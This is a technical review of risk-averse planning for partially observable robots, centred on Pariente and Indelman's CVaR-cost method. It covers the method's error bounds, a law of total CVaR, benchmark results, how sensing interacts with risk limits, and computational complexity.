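The CVaR cost is a single number for each belief and action, so the problem is still a belief MDP in which the agent minimises an expected sum. A planner that already stores particle beliefs, such as PFT-DPW, only has to average the costs of the worst fraction α of the particles at each belief instead of all of them. The iterated-CVaR versions of these planners needed a new way of combining values and a new exploration rule.

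Pariente and Indelman say that any planner for expected costs will work, but searches like POMCP, which follow one simulated state at a time, would have to store a set of states at each node. If the set is small, the estimated CVaR cost tends to be too low, because the set often contains no rare but costly states.

Since the recursion is ordinary, a plan that is optimal now remains optimal after the next observation. Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli introduced objectives of this form for problems without hidden states in 2016, under the name *expected conditional risk measures*. These calculate the risk of each period's cost given what the agent knew one period earlier, average it over what the agent might know, and add up the periods. Yu and Shen (2024), in *On the Value of Risk-Averse Multistage Stochastic Programming in Capacity Planning*, use them to decide when to add capacity under uncertain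 demand, and show that the measures are time-consistent.

Yu and Ying (*On the Global Convergence of Risk-Averse Natural Policy Gradient Methods*, 2023) prove that a learning algorithm converges to an optimal policy for such a measure. Their agent must choose a trial threshold for CVaR one step before the cost arrives and then remember it, which enlarges both the state and action spaces. A POMDP planner can avoid this by calculating the CVaR cost directly from the particles. Both papers use a weighted mix of the average and CVaR. A designer could do the same here, since Pariente and Indelman note that their approach extends to any coherent risk measure.

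### Why the sampling error does not depend on α

To evaluate a fixed policy, the planner samples $N$ next beliefs $b'_1,\dots,b'_N$ and averages their estimated values. The true and estimated values of an action are

$$Q(b,a)=c_\alpha(b,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(b')],\qquad \hat Q(b,a)=c_\alpha(b,a)+\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\hat V(b'_i).$$

Both contain the same CVaR cost, calculated from the same particles, so it cancels when one subtracts them:

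$$Q-\hat Q=\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}[V(b')]-\frac1N\sum_i V(b'_i)\Big)+\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_i\big(V(b'_i)-\hat V(b'_i)\big).$$

The first term is the error from averaging $N$ samples instead of all possible next beliefs. If there are $n$ steps after the current one, the values lie within a range of $n\,\Delta R$, where $\Delta R$ is the range of the one-step cost. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard error bound for averages, then applies. The second term is an average of the errors one step ahead, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The errors therefore add up in proportion to $n+(n-1)+\dots+1$. With probability at least 1 − η,

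$$|Q-\hat Q|\le \Delta R\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2(N^n-1)}{\eta(N-1)}}.$$

This is the same bound as for an ordinary planner. The cancellation has little to do with CVaR, since any bounded cost that the planner can calculate exactly from the particles would also cancel. The number of samples matters far more than α. With three further steps, 100 sampled beliefs per step and η = 0.05, the bound is about 1.5 times the range of a one-step cost, even though the tree has a million beliefs at its deepest level.

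Pariente and Indelman contrast this with their bound for iterated CVaR, which grows as a power of 1/α. That growth comes from a loose step in the proof, as the last section explained, but the two methods still differ. Iterated CVaR requires estimating a tail from the sampled beliefs, while this method requires estimating only an average.

They prove a similar bound for sparse sampling, where the planner also chooses the actions. They leave to future work a bound for PFT-DPW or POMCPOW, the two searches in their experiments.

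### The error from using particles

The bound above compares two calculations on the particle belief MDP. Pariente and Indelman relate this MDP to the original POMDP by comparing the distribution of the immediate cost under the true belief with its distribution under the particles. Let $g_t$ be the largest gap between the two distribution functions $t$ steps ahead.

A gap of $g$ can change CVaR by at most $g\,\Delta R/\alpha$, where $\Delta R$ is the range of costs. In the worst case, a probability $g$ moves from the lowest cost to the highest, and the effect is divided by $\alpha$ because CVaR averages over only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. For example, if costs range from 0 to 100 and the particles miss a 5% chance of a cost of 100, the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ can be too low by 0.05 × 100 / 0.2 = 25.

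The recursion averages the values of future beliefs, so it adds these errors without magnifying them again:

$$\big|Q_{\text{POMDP}}-Q_{\text{particle}}\big|\le\frac{\Delta R}{\alpha}\sum_{t=0}^{n}\gamma^t g_t.$$

The factor 1/α therefore enters once, however long the horizon. With $M$ particles, every gap is at most $g$ with probability at least 1 − η if

$$2\Big(\Big\lceil\frac{4d}{g}\Big\rceil+2\Big)(n+1)\exp\Big(-\frac{M g^2}{8d^2}\Big)\le\eta.$$

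Here $d$ limits how much more probable a state can be under the true belief than under the distribution from which the filter drew its particles. (The published theorem multiplies the final bound by $d$ once more, which the proof does not require.)

These conditions are demanding even in the best case, $d=1$. Over ten steps with α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, bringing $g$ down to α takes about 7,800 particles. At that point the bound equals the largest possible difference between two total costs, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing the bound to a tenth of that difference takes about 960,000 particles. The experiments used 200 particles, and Pariente and Indelman acknowledge that the theory requires more and regard the requirement as conservative.

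In practice $d$ exceeds 1, because the theorem assumes a filter that draws particles without using the observations, then uses them only to weight the particles. In the first trolley example, one "blocked" reading raised the probability of an obstacle from 0.26 to 0.584. That makes $d$ about 2.2, which multiplies the required number of particles by about five. More readings can raise $d$ further. Many filters resample to control this problem, but the theorem does not cover resampling.

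The theorem also evaluates both problems on the same sequences of observations. A planner that uses particles has to predict the observations from them, and its predictions may be wrong. A second bound in the paper adds a term for this mismatch. The term does not contain 1/α, but it is small only if the planner can accurately predict the sensor's observations from the particles.

### The law of total CVaR

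A robot that will receive a reading $z$ before it acts can calculate the CVaR of a cost $X$ in two ways. It can ignore the reading, or it can calculate CVaR after each possible reading and average the results. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) points out that the two agree for expectations but not for CVaR. Pariente and Indelman prove which one is larger, and call the result the law of total CVaR:

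$$\sum_z P(z)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X\mid z)\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X).$$

The proof uses the minimisation formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev. For any trial threshold $w$ and any reading,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X\mid z)\le w+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-w)^+\mid z\big],$$

because CVaR is the minimum of the right-hand side over all thresholds. Averaging both sides over the readings gives

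$$\sum_z P(z)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X\mid z)\le w+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-w)^+\big].$$

This holds for every $w$, including the one that minimises the right-hand side, and that minimum is the overall CVaR. A robot that knows the reading can choose a separate threshold for each case, which can lower the average but cannot raise it. *On the Expected Maximum Deficit and the Optimal Allocation of Reserves* (2026) proves a similar inequality for a broader family of risk measures, applied to the running maximum of a loss.

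The three sensors from the first section show how large the difference can be. The trolley is in the lane with probability 0.26, a collision costs 100, and the robot takes a reading and drives on whatever the result. The table gives the results for α = 0.2.

| Sensor | Probability of an obstacle after the reading | CVaR cost after the reading | Average CVaR cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 0.26 | 100 | 100 |
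| Original | 0.584 or 0.081 | 100 or 40 | 62 |
| Perfect | 1 or 0 | 100 or 0 | 26 |

The law guarantees that better sensing lowers the score of any fixed sequence of actions, and a robot that can respond to its readings can lower it further. A planner that minimises the CVaR cost therefore never has a reason to refuse a free reading. By contrast, better sensing can worsen a plan's score when CVaR applies to future beliefs, and can make the plan fail a belief-wise constraint.

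The drawback is that the robot will also take costly readings it can't use. All three robots in the table have the same 26% chance of a collision. Suppose the robot must drive on, and a perfect reading costs 50. Its score is 100 without the reading and 50 + 26 = 76 with it, so the robot takes the reading. Its average real cost rises from 26 to 76, while the chance of a collision stays at 26%. The objective rewards certainty for its own sake, like the information rewards of Araya-López and colleagues, although the designer may only have wanted caution. The drawback matters less when the robot can still change its plan after the reading.

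### Bounds from recorded runs

Records of simulated runs may contain the true states and actions but not the beliefs. Since each run has its own observations, pooling the states from many runs does not recover the belief in any one of them. Pariente and Indelman use the law of total CVaR to bound the value of a policy π from such records:

$$\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[c(s_t,a_t)]\ \le\ V^\pi(b_0)\ \le\ \sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(c(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

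In the table, the perfect sensor reaches the lower bound of 26 and the broken one reaches the upper bound of 100. The perfect sensor is a counterexample to Pariente and Indelman's statement that the two bounds meet when the beliefs are fully informative, because its beliefs contain no uncertainty and the bounds still differ. For α below 1, the bounds meet only if the cost at each step is the same in every run.

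With a finite number of runs, the upper bound also needs a margin for sampling error. For 500 runs of 50 steps, with α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, this margin is about 87% of the range of possible total costs. Reducing it to 10% would take about 38,000 runs.

### Tests on four tasks

Pariente and Indelman compared PFT-DPW and POMCPOW in three versions each: the ordinary search, the iterated-CVaR search and the search with the CVaR cost. Every planner ran for 500 episodes per task, with α = 0.1, 200 particles and four seconds of planning per step. The tasks were:

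- *LightDark:* a robot crosses a small area where an obstacle carries a penalty of 400 with probability 0.1.
- *Push:* a robot pushes an object past an obstacle, with a penalty of 50 for a collision with probability 0.1.
- *Laser tag:* a robot chases an opponent across a floor with two danger zones. A step in a zone pays +10 with probability 0.9 and −90 with probability 0.1.
- *PacMan:* an agent avoids two ghosts, with a penalty of 100 for a collision with probability 0.2.

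Each cell in the table gives the average number of dangerous encounters per episode, followed by the average return over the worst tenth of episodes (static CVaR). A higher return is better.

| Task and search | Ordinary | Iterated CVaR | CVaR cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark, PFT-DPW | 2.16, −463.4 | 0.97, −290.5 | 0.61, −186.1 |
| LightDark, POMCPOW | 2.28, −451.9 | 0.31, −76.6 | 0.45, −86.2 |
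| Push, PFT-DPW | 2.83, −51.8 | 3.60, −62.5 | 1.78, −33.3 |
| Push, POMCPOW | 2.79, −44.9 | 2.18, −33.1 | 1.66, −22.4 |
| Laser tag, PFT-DPW | 2.38, −67.3 | 1.59, −60.8 | 0.14, −20.3 |
| Laser tag, POMCPOW | 4.03, −83.2 | 0.02, −11.4 | 0.04, −11.5 |
| PacMan, PFT-DPW | 0.73, −43.0 | 0.76, −48.9 | 0.53, −42.7 |
| PacMan, POMCPOW | 0.90, −67.6 | 0.63, −41.6 | 0.57, −45.5 |

The CVaR cost reduced dangerous encounters in all eight comparisons with the ordinary planners. The largest change was in laser tag, where POMCPOW's steps in danger fell from 4.03 to 0.04 and it still caught the opponent every time.

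The comparison with iterated CVaR is closer. With PFT-DPW, the CVaR cost did better on every task. With POMCPOW, iterated CVaR had fewer dangerous encounters on LightDark, and the two were about equal in laser tag. Iterated CVaR also had the best static CVaR on LightDark, with −76.6 against −86.2 for the CVaR cost, and was narrowly ahead in laser tag and PacMan. The CVaR cost was clearly ahead only on Push. These results contradict Pariente and Indelman's statement that the CVaR-cost planners have the best static CVaR in all environments. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures, so the narrow differences may be noise.

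On Push, the CVaR cost reduced collisions by about 40%, but the share of episodes that reached the goal also fell, from 68% to 27% with PFT-DPW and from 64% to 33% with POMCPOW. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *POMDPPlanners*, a description of the software behind these tests, warn that a collision rate of zero may only mean that the agent never moved. The lower collision rate on Push is misleading in a similar way, though to a lesser degree, because POMCPOW had 5.0 collisions per completed push with the CVaR cost and 4.4 without it. Iterated CVaR had 3.1 and reached the goal most often, in 71% of episodes. Pariente and Indelman suggest that a larger α would give a better balance, but they varied α only on LightDark and laser tag.

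In PacMan, the CVaR cost lowered the average return of PFT-DPW from −5.2 to −14.3 and left the worst tenth of its returns almost unchanged, but it reduced ghost collisions by about a quarter.

### What the planners were tuned for

Pariente and Indelman tuned every planner's search settings to minimise the CVaR-cost score, and then used that score as their main measure. Only one of the three methods had this score as its objective, though they describe the comparison as fair because all the planners were tuned to the same target. They calculated the score from each planner's own particles, so a planner whose particles missed a danger would score better. The counts of dangerous encounters are more convincing because they record what happened. Pariente and Indelman also say that iterated CVaR needs tuning for each environment to be competitive, but they tuned all the planners that way.

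The LightDark results suggest that the ordinary planners searched badly. An ordinary planner maximises the average return, so with enough search no other planner should beat it on that measure. Yet ordinary POMCPOW averaged −104.1, against −23.3 with the CVaR cost. The tuned search depth was 15 for ordinary POMCPOW, and 2 and 3 for the other two versions. A penalty that occurs in one in ten obstacle hits is also easy to miss in four seconds of simulation. Some of the improvement on this task therefore probably comes from an easier search problem rather than from risk aversion.

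Further tests with PFT-DPW support the basic method. At α = 1, the CVaR-cost version scored about the same as the ordinary one, as it should. It also kept its advantage with 50 to 500 particles, though the size varied. On LightDark with 100 particles, the CVaR-cost score fell 45%, from 913 to 498, compared with 81% in the main test. In laser tag, both versions scored worse with 500 particles, probably because larger beliefs left less time for the search.

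### Random penalties and hidden states

The tests are also an odd match for a method that targets uncertainty about the current state, because the penalties are random even when the state is known. In laser tag, the average payoff in a danger zone is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. An ordinary planner therefore has no reason to avoid the zone, and the ordinary POMCPOW had the highest average return of the six planners. If each particle's cost were its average cost given the state, the CVaR cost of being in the zone would also be zero. The method detects the danger only because the planner draws a random payoff for each particle, so a robot using it would avoid the zone even if it knew exactly where it was.

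This setting is not standard for the task. In the POMDPPlanners documentation, the default penalty for a danger zone is 5 points, so even an ordinary planner has an incentive to avoid it.

The exact cancellation in the error bound also no longer holds when payoffs are random, because the CVaR cost has its own sampling error. If 200 equally weighted particles are all in the danger zone, the true CVaR cost at α = 0.1 is 90. The sample will often contain fewer than 20 bad payoffs, so the estimate averages about 82.

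Simply increasing the penalty might have had much the same effect. On LightDark, let $p$ be the probability that the robot is in the obstacle. Leaving other costs aside, the expected penalty is $0.1p\times400=40p$ and the CVaR cost is $0.1p\times400/0.1=400p$, so using CVaR is equivalent to multiplying the penalty by ten. The same is true in Push, and in PacMan as long as the probability of a collision is at most one half. In laser tag, it is equivalent to a fixed penalty of 90. The experiments did not include an ordinary planner with these larger penalties, so they don't show that CVaR is better than a larger penalty. A task with many degrees of damage, like the costs of the ten particles, would be a better test.

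### An objective without a limit

Minimising the CVaR cost makes dangerous beliefs less attractive but does not rule any of them out. If the reward for reaching a goal is large enough, the robot will accept any CVaR cost on the way.

The sum of CVaR costs does not limit the tail of the total cost either. Pariente and Indelman warn that the sum may underestimate the risk of a whole run when costs at different steps are strongly correlated. This can happen even in a single step. With the perfect sensor, the average CVaR cost is 26, but the worst fifth of runs all end in a collision costing 100. The sum can also overestimate the risk. Suppose a robot with no useful sensor faces ten independent hazards, each with a 2% chance of costing 100. At α = 0.1, each step has a CVaR cost of 20, so the sum is 200, but the CVaR of the total cost is only 117.

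A designer could instead limit the expected sum of CVaR costs, but this limit, like any expected-cost budget, would average over observations. With the original sensor, the average is 62, so a budget of 65 allows the robot to drive on even after "blocked", when the CVaR cost is 100. To prevent that, the designer has to limit the CVaR cost at each belief separately, as a belief-wise constraint does.

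## Which uncertainty should the risk measure cover?

Pariente and Indelman distinguish CVaR methods by whether they target the total return, the next belief or the current state. A small example, original to this report, shows how much the choice of target matters. A robot can get past an obstacle in four ways. The cost is how many centimetres the robot ends up inside the obstacle, and any contact counts as a failure.

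- *Action A* costs 100 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The robot gets no information about the outcome.
- *Action B* costs 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. Again the robot gets no information.
- *Action C* has the same costs and probabilities as B, but a perfect sensor then reveals the outcome.
- *Action D* costs 5 for certain.

### Four actions under every rule

The table shows each action's scores for α = 0.1. The last two rows give the results of a belief-wise test, which requires the CVaR within the next belief to be at most κ = 6.

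| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Failure probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Expected CVaR within the next belief | 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| CVaR over next beliefs of expected cost | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| CVaR of realised cost | 50 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Belief-wise test, ε = 0 | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| Belief-wise test, ε = 0.05 | fails | passes | passes | passes |

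The expected costs are 0.05 × 100 = 5 for A, 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for B and C, and 5 for D. The failure probabilities are given in the descriptions. The CVaR of the realised cost is again 50 for A and 5 for B and C, because A has the same costs as the deep belief in the earlier comparison of collision depths, and B and C have the same costs as the shallow belief. D has only one possible cost, 5, so its CVaR is also 5.

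The other entries depend on what the robot knows afterwards. A, B and D each lead to only one possible next belief. The CVaR within that belief is 50, 5 and 5 respectively, and the expected cost is 5, 0.5 and 5. Because there is only one belief, taking an average or a CVaR across beliefs leaves these values unchanged, so the table lists them as they are.

After C, the robot knows whether it is 10 cm inside the obstacle, which has probability 0.05, or clear of it. The CVaR is 10 within the first belief and 0 within the second, so its expected value is 0.5. The expected costs are also 10 and 0, so the CVaR of expected cost over the two beliefs is (0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × 0)/0.1 = 5. The first belief fails the belief-wise test and has probability 0.05, so C passes only if ε is at least 0.05.

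Expected cost gives A and D the same score, although A can end in a collision a metre deep and D is a scrape. A designer could separate them without CVaR by squaring the depth, which gives expected costs of 500 for A, 5 for B and C, and 25 for D. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, warn that reshaping costs in this way can turn into "cost function hacking" and make a robot behave irrationally. The criticism is fair if the designer picks the exponent to get the desired behaviour, but not if damage grows with the square of the depth.

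A and B have the same failure probability, and if A's fell to 4.9%, a robot that minimised failure probability would choose A. Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example for VaR. One option has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, and the other has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, each with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. At a tail fraction of 0.3, VaR is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second. A robot that minimises VaR therefore accepts a one-in-five chance of a ten billion cost to lower VaR by 0.01, while a robot that minimises CVaR chooses the first option.

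The CVaR of the realised cost separates A from B but gives B, C and D the same score, although contact is certain with D. The CVaR over next beliefs gives A, C and D the same score. With a limit of 6, it would permit A, which has by far the deepest collisions, because the robot would not detect them.

### How sensing changes the score

Actions B and C cause equally frequent and deep collisions and differ only in what the robot learns. Yet the two CVaR rules that depend on the next belief rank them in opposite orders. The expected CVaR within the next belief is ten times higher for B, and the CVaR over next beliefs is ten times higher for C. This happens because the sensor turns uncertainty within one belief into a difference between two possible beliefs, and each rule applies CVaR to only one of these.

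Neither score can exceed the CVaR of the realised cost. For the expected CVaR within the next belief, this is the law of total CVaR. For the CVaR over next beliefs, let $X$ be the realised cost and $z$ the reading. For any trial threshold $w$,

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid z]-w\big)^+\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[(X-w)^+\mid z\big],$$

because averaging first lets costs below $w$ offset costs above it. Averaging over the readings and minimising over $w$, as in the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, gives

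$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid z]\big)\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X).$$

A limit on either score is therefore weaker than the same limit on the CVaR of the realised cost, and the gap can be large. If the robot takes action A with C's perfect sensor, the expected CVaR within the next belief falls from 50 to 5 and the CVaR over next beliefs rises from 5 to 50, while the CVaR of the realised cost stays at 50.

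The belief-wise test with ε = 0 passes B and rejects C, so a designer could get C approved by disconnecting the sensor. Setting ε to 0.05 removes this penalty on sensing, but it also lets action A pass with a perfect sensor. Only one belief in twenty fails, and Zhitnikov and Indelman's outer requirement counts failing beliefs without measuring how bad they are. Adding a sensor that only reports a collision after it has happened would therefore be enough to get action A permitted.

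Applying CVaR in both places, first within each next belief and then over the beliefs, gives 50, 5, 5 and 5, the same as the CVaR of the realised cost. The two no longer agree when the sensor is imperfect. Suppose B comes with a warning light that turns on in 10% of runs, including every run with a collision. When the light is on, the chance of a collision is one half, so the CVaR within that belief is 10. Those runs make up the worst tenth of the next beliefs, so the final score is also 10, compared with 5 for a perfect sensor or no sensor.

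Some measures do give the same result in one step or two. Tao, Delage and Xu (2025), in *Risk-averse Decision Making with Contextual Information*, show this for the entropic risk measure,

$$R(X)=\frac1\theta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta X}\big],$$

where a larger $\theta$ means more risk aversion. Applying it within each belief and then over the beliefs cancels the inner logarithm against the outer exponential, which leaves the measure of the realised cost. With $\theta=0.1$ per centimetre, A scores 70, B and C score 0.8, and D scores 5, with or without a sensor.

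The drawback is that the entropic measure lacks positive homogeneity, so its ranking can depend on the unit of cost. If someone converts the depths to millimetres and leaves $\theta$ at 0.1, B scores 70 and D scores 50, which reverses their order. The designer therefore has to choose $\theta$ for a particular unit, and its value has no direct meaning like "the worst tenth".

### A deposit for the robot's owner

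Majumdar and Pavone derive their requirements for a risk measure from a fictional Robot Certification Agency. Before a robot may operate, its owner must leave a deposit large enough to convince the agency that the owner can pay the possible costs. The risk is the size of this deposit, so the costs must be expressed in money.

They propose six axioms for setting the deposit. Four are the coherence properties of Artzner and colleagues. The fifth, *comonotone additivity*, requires the combined deposit for two costs that always rise and fall together to equal the sum of their separate deposits, since neither cost offsets the other. The sixth, *law invariance*, requires equal deposits for costs with the same distribution. CVaR, expected cost and the worst case all satisfy the six axioms.

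The popular sum of mean and variance does not even satisfy monotonicity. In one of their examples, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The first never costs more than the second, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.44 for the second, so a robot minimizing this measure would choose the second.

The owner faces the same repair bills with the same probabilities for B and C, so by law invariance the deposit should be the same. The CVaR of the realised cost satisfies this condition, but both rules that depend on the next belief violate it when judged by the realised cost.

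The axioms are less decisive for a sequence of decisions. In that setting, Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying a one-step measure repeatedly, as iterated CVaR does, so that present and future rankings agree. But in the warning-light example, a measure built this way can require a deposit of 10 in one case and 5 in another for identical repair bills. Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge that the repeated measure is harder to interpret and leave open whether this difficulty is avoidable.

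### From the start or in every information state

A requirement can apply on average, as judged before the robot observes anything (*ex ante*), or in every state of information the robot may reach (*ex post*). *Bayesian Persuasion under Ex Ante and Ex Post Constraints* (2020), a paper on how one party can influence another by choosing what to reveal, defines both using a function $f$ of the posterior belief. An ex ante constraint limits the average of $f$ over the possible posteriors, $\mathbb{E}[f]\le c$, and an ex post constraint requires $f\le c$ at every one of them. For the same $f$ and $c$, the ex post constraint is stronger.

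An ex post constraint can also be written as an average, $\mathbb{E}[\max(f,c)]\le c$. A belief whose $f$ is below the limit $c$ counts as $c$, so it cannot offset a belief above the limit. If $f$ is the CVaR within the next belief and $c = 6$, C has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a modified average of 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 10 = 6.2, which exceeds the limit.

One argument for a requirement that binds in every state is that a decision should not depend on scenarios the robot knows can no longer occur, which Majumdar and Pavone call the *local property*. Suppose a robot has just detected someone in a lane that was probably going to be empty. If the requirement binds only from the start, the earlier probability of an empty lane can still justify driving on, even though it does not reduce the danger to that person.

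They also object to measures that reject a plan now even though it will be acceptable in every state the robot can reach next. Their example uses CVaR with α = 2/3, and simpler numbers show the same effect. Suppose the robot is equally likely to reach either of two states. In one, the final cost is 10, −10 or −10 with equal probability, and in the other it is 20, −20 or −20, where negative costs are gains. The worst two thirds of outcomes average zero in both states. From the start, the worst four of the six outcomes are 20, 10, −10 and −10, which average 2.5. An agency with a limit of zero would refuse the plan today, knowing that it would approve the plan tomorrow in either state.

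This looks irrational for an agency that supervises one robot and can wait a day. It is easier to defend for an insurer that covers thousands of robots, because the insurer pays for all the losses and has little reason to group them by what each robot knew halfway through.

The main argument for applying the requirement only at the start is that applying it after an observation can penalize detecting a collision rather than causing one. Once the sensor reveals C's collision, the CVaR is 10 and no later action can lower it. A requirement that applies after the reading therefore rules out C because the collision is accurately reported, but allows B, which causes the same collision without reporting it.

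A requirement that must hold in every state can also make free information harmful. Suppose a robot earns 10 for passing an obstacle, even if it collides, and 0 for stopping, and passing has a 5% chance of a collision. If the limit on the probability of collision is 5%, the robot may pass. But if it gets a perfect reading before it moves, and the limit applies again after the reading, it must stop in the 5% of cases where it would collide, so its expected reward falls from 10 to 9.5.

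This problem is old in operations research. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave a chance-constrained example in which sample information has negative value and perfect information is worth even less. A reply, *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, soon followed. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, used a numerical example to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

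The result is surprising because, as I. J. Good argued in 1967, an agent who maximises expected utility should always accept free and relevant information. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) gives a condition that helps explain the difference. Free information can hurt an agent only if the agent cannot ignore it. In an example where the agent judges each policy by its worst expected value over a set of probability distributions, having to act on the information lowers the best guaranteed value from 0 to −1/2. A limit that applies after each reading similarly prevents the agent from ignoring the reading.

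The reward of 10, however, does not include the harm from a collision. The reading reduces the chance of a collision from 5% to zero. If a collision carries a penalty of 100, the reading raises the expected net value from 10 − 5 = 5 to 9.5. It lowers the reward by 0.5 but prevents every collision, and it only seems harmful because the objective doesn't count the harm from collisions within the permitted 5%.

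An aversion to information does not always show that a risk measure is defective. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* points out that Good's argument assumes the agent is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule (conditionalisation). An agent that is unsure of this can be rationally required to refuse free information. This has some relevance to robots, since a particle filter only approximates Bayes' rule. *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* (2020) argues that if the kind of risk avoidance defended by the philosopher Lara Buchak is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even when the goal is to form accurate beliefs.

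Welfare economists have a similar dispute over whether to judge a risky policy by people's prospects or by how they end up, and *Assessing risky social situations* reports no consensus. Their question is about people rather than states of information, but a state of information can identify a group of people. If one in twenty of the people a robot meets uses a wheelchair, and the robot hits every wheelchair user and nobody else, its failure probability is 5% per encounter. A 5% limit applied only at the start allows this, but a limit that also applies after the robot has recognised the wheelchair forbids it, because a collision is then certain.

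### Applying the limit when the robot decides

Much of this disagreement is about when the reading arrives. A reading that arrives before the robot moves can help it avoid a collision, so it makes sense to apply the requirement after that reading. C's reading arrives after the collision, too late to prevent it. A designer can account for this difference by testing each action just before the robot takes it, using the predicted cost under the robot's current belief.

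With a CVaR limit of 6, this test rejects A and permits B, C and D. A sensor that reports the outcome afterwards doesn't change these results. If the robot gets the warning light's signal before it moves, the CVaR of B rises to 10 and the robot has to choose another action. Pariente and Indelman calculate their CVaR cost at this same point, from the current belief and the proposed action, but use it as a penalty rather than a limit. Their method therefore gives B and C the same score for the collision itself. A reading taken after the action affects only the costs of later steps.

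A series of such tests does not limit the total risk of a long drive, so the designer also needs a requirement from the start. That requirement limits the harm the plan causes over all its possible outcomes, and the test before each action stops the robot from using up the permitted harm on a collision it can predict.

### Which rule suits which requirement

Wang and Chapman (2021) argue in *Risk-averse autonomous systems* that the right way to assess risk depends on the application. An expected-cost limit suits quantities that add up over many runs and can acceptably be averaged, such as energy, wear and delivery time. A limit on failure probability suits a certification target for a whole flight or drive, provided all failures are equally unacceptable.

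The CVaR of the realised cost is the natural choice when severity matters and one party pays for everything, as with the agency's deposit. It is also the fairest of the CVaR rules for comparing robots with different sensors, because a sensor improves the score only if the robot uses it to avoid harm. The designer should set this limit at the start and track how much of it the robot has used. Resetting the limit after each observation is common in finance, where banks recalculate a ten-day VaR from current information, but *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) notes that this leads to inconsistent decisions over time.

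A CVaR limit within each belief suits an operating rule such as "do not move if a serious collision is plausible given current information". If ε = 0 and the robot checks the limit before each action, the limit protects whoever is in front of the robot now. A positive ε is reasonable for sensor readings so rare that planning for all of them would stop the robot from moving, but the designer should then also limit how severe the outcomes can be after those readings.

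The expected CVaR within the next belief works better as an objective than as a limit. Tao and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that any policy minimising it also minimises CVaR after every observation, except for a set of observations with probability zero. Applying CVaR over the beliefs as well removes this guarantee, because outcomes outside the tail no longer affect the score. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (Shapiro and Ugurlu, 2018) gives an example with two equally likely branches whose lowest possible costs are 1 and 4. A policy with a cost of 2 in the first branch is still optimal for any α below one half, because only the cost of 4 counts.

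The CVaR over next beliefs, which Pariente and Indelman use in their iterated planner, suits requirements that depend on a future estimate rather than the eventual outcome. A trader who borrows money to buy shares has to provide more cash when the estimated value of the shares falls, even if it later recovers. For that trader, information that changes the estimate is a risk in itself, so the score should rise when more information is expected. A robot's collision causes damage whether or not the estimate changes, so this measure is a poor choice for limiting physical harm.

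## Why these problems are hard to compute

Much of the difficulty of finding a policy that satisfies the designer's rule comes from the hidden state, and would remain if the robot only minimised expected cost. Constraints and risk measures add different amounts of difficulty depending on the rule. A budget can make an easy problem intractable, while the CVaR cost adds very little difficulty.

### The difficulty that hidden states bring

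An agent that sees its state can find an optimal policy in polynomial time, which means time bounded by a power of the problem's size. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that finite-horizon planning is PSPACE-complete when the state is only partly observable. This makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes all of NP and is probably larger. If the agent gets no observations, the problem is only NP-complete. Observations help the agent but make planning harder, because the plan must specify an action for every possible sequence of observations rather than follow one fixed list of actions.

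Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even after unlimited precomputation, an agent most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory. Considering only policies with short descriptions makes the problem somewhat easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places the search for the best such policy in the class NP^PP, between NP and PSPACE, and finds that even calculating the expected reward of one is intractable in general.

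With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy's expected reward exceeds a given threshold. Even approximating the best value is undecidable without discounting, but discounting makes approximation possible because a planner can then ignore rewards far enough in the future.

### What a budget adds

An ordinary POMDP with a small constant horizon is easy in theory, because the belief tree has polynomial size and the planner can search all of it. Khonji and colleagues proved that adding a budget or a chance constraint makes finding the best deterministic policy NP-hard, even with a horizon of two and a fully observable state.

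The proof uses the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Suppose a dispatcher sends the robot to one of $n$ aisles at random. The robot sees which aisle it is in, then takes either a slow, safe route or a fast route with some extra reward and some risk of collision. Without a limit on risk, it can choose the better route in each aisle separately. With a limit on the overall probability of collision, the risks in all the aisles count toward the same limit, even though the robot visits only one aisle per run. It then has to find the set of aisles where taking the fast route adds the most reward while keeping the total risk within the limit.

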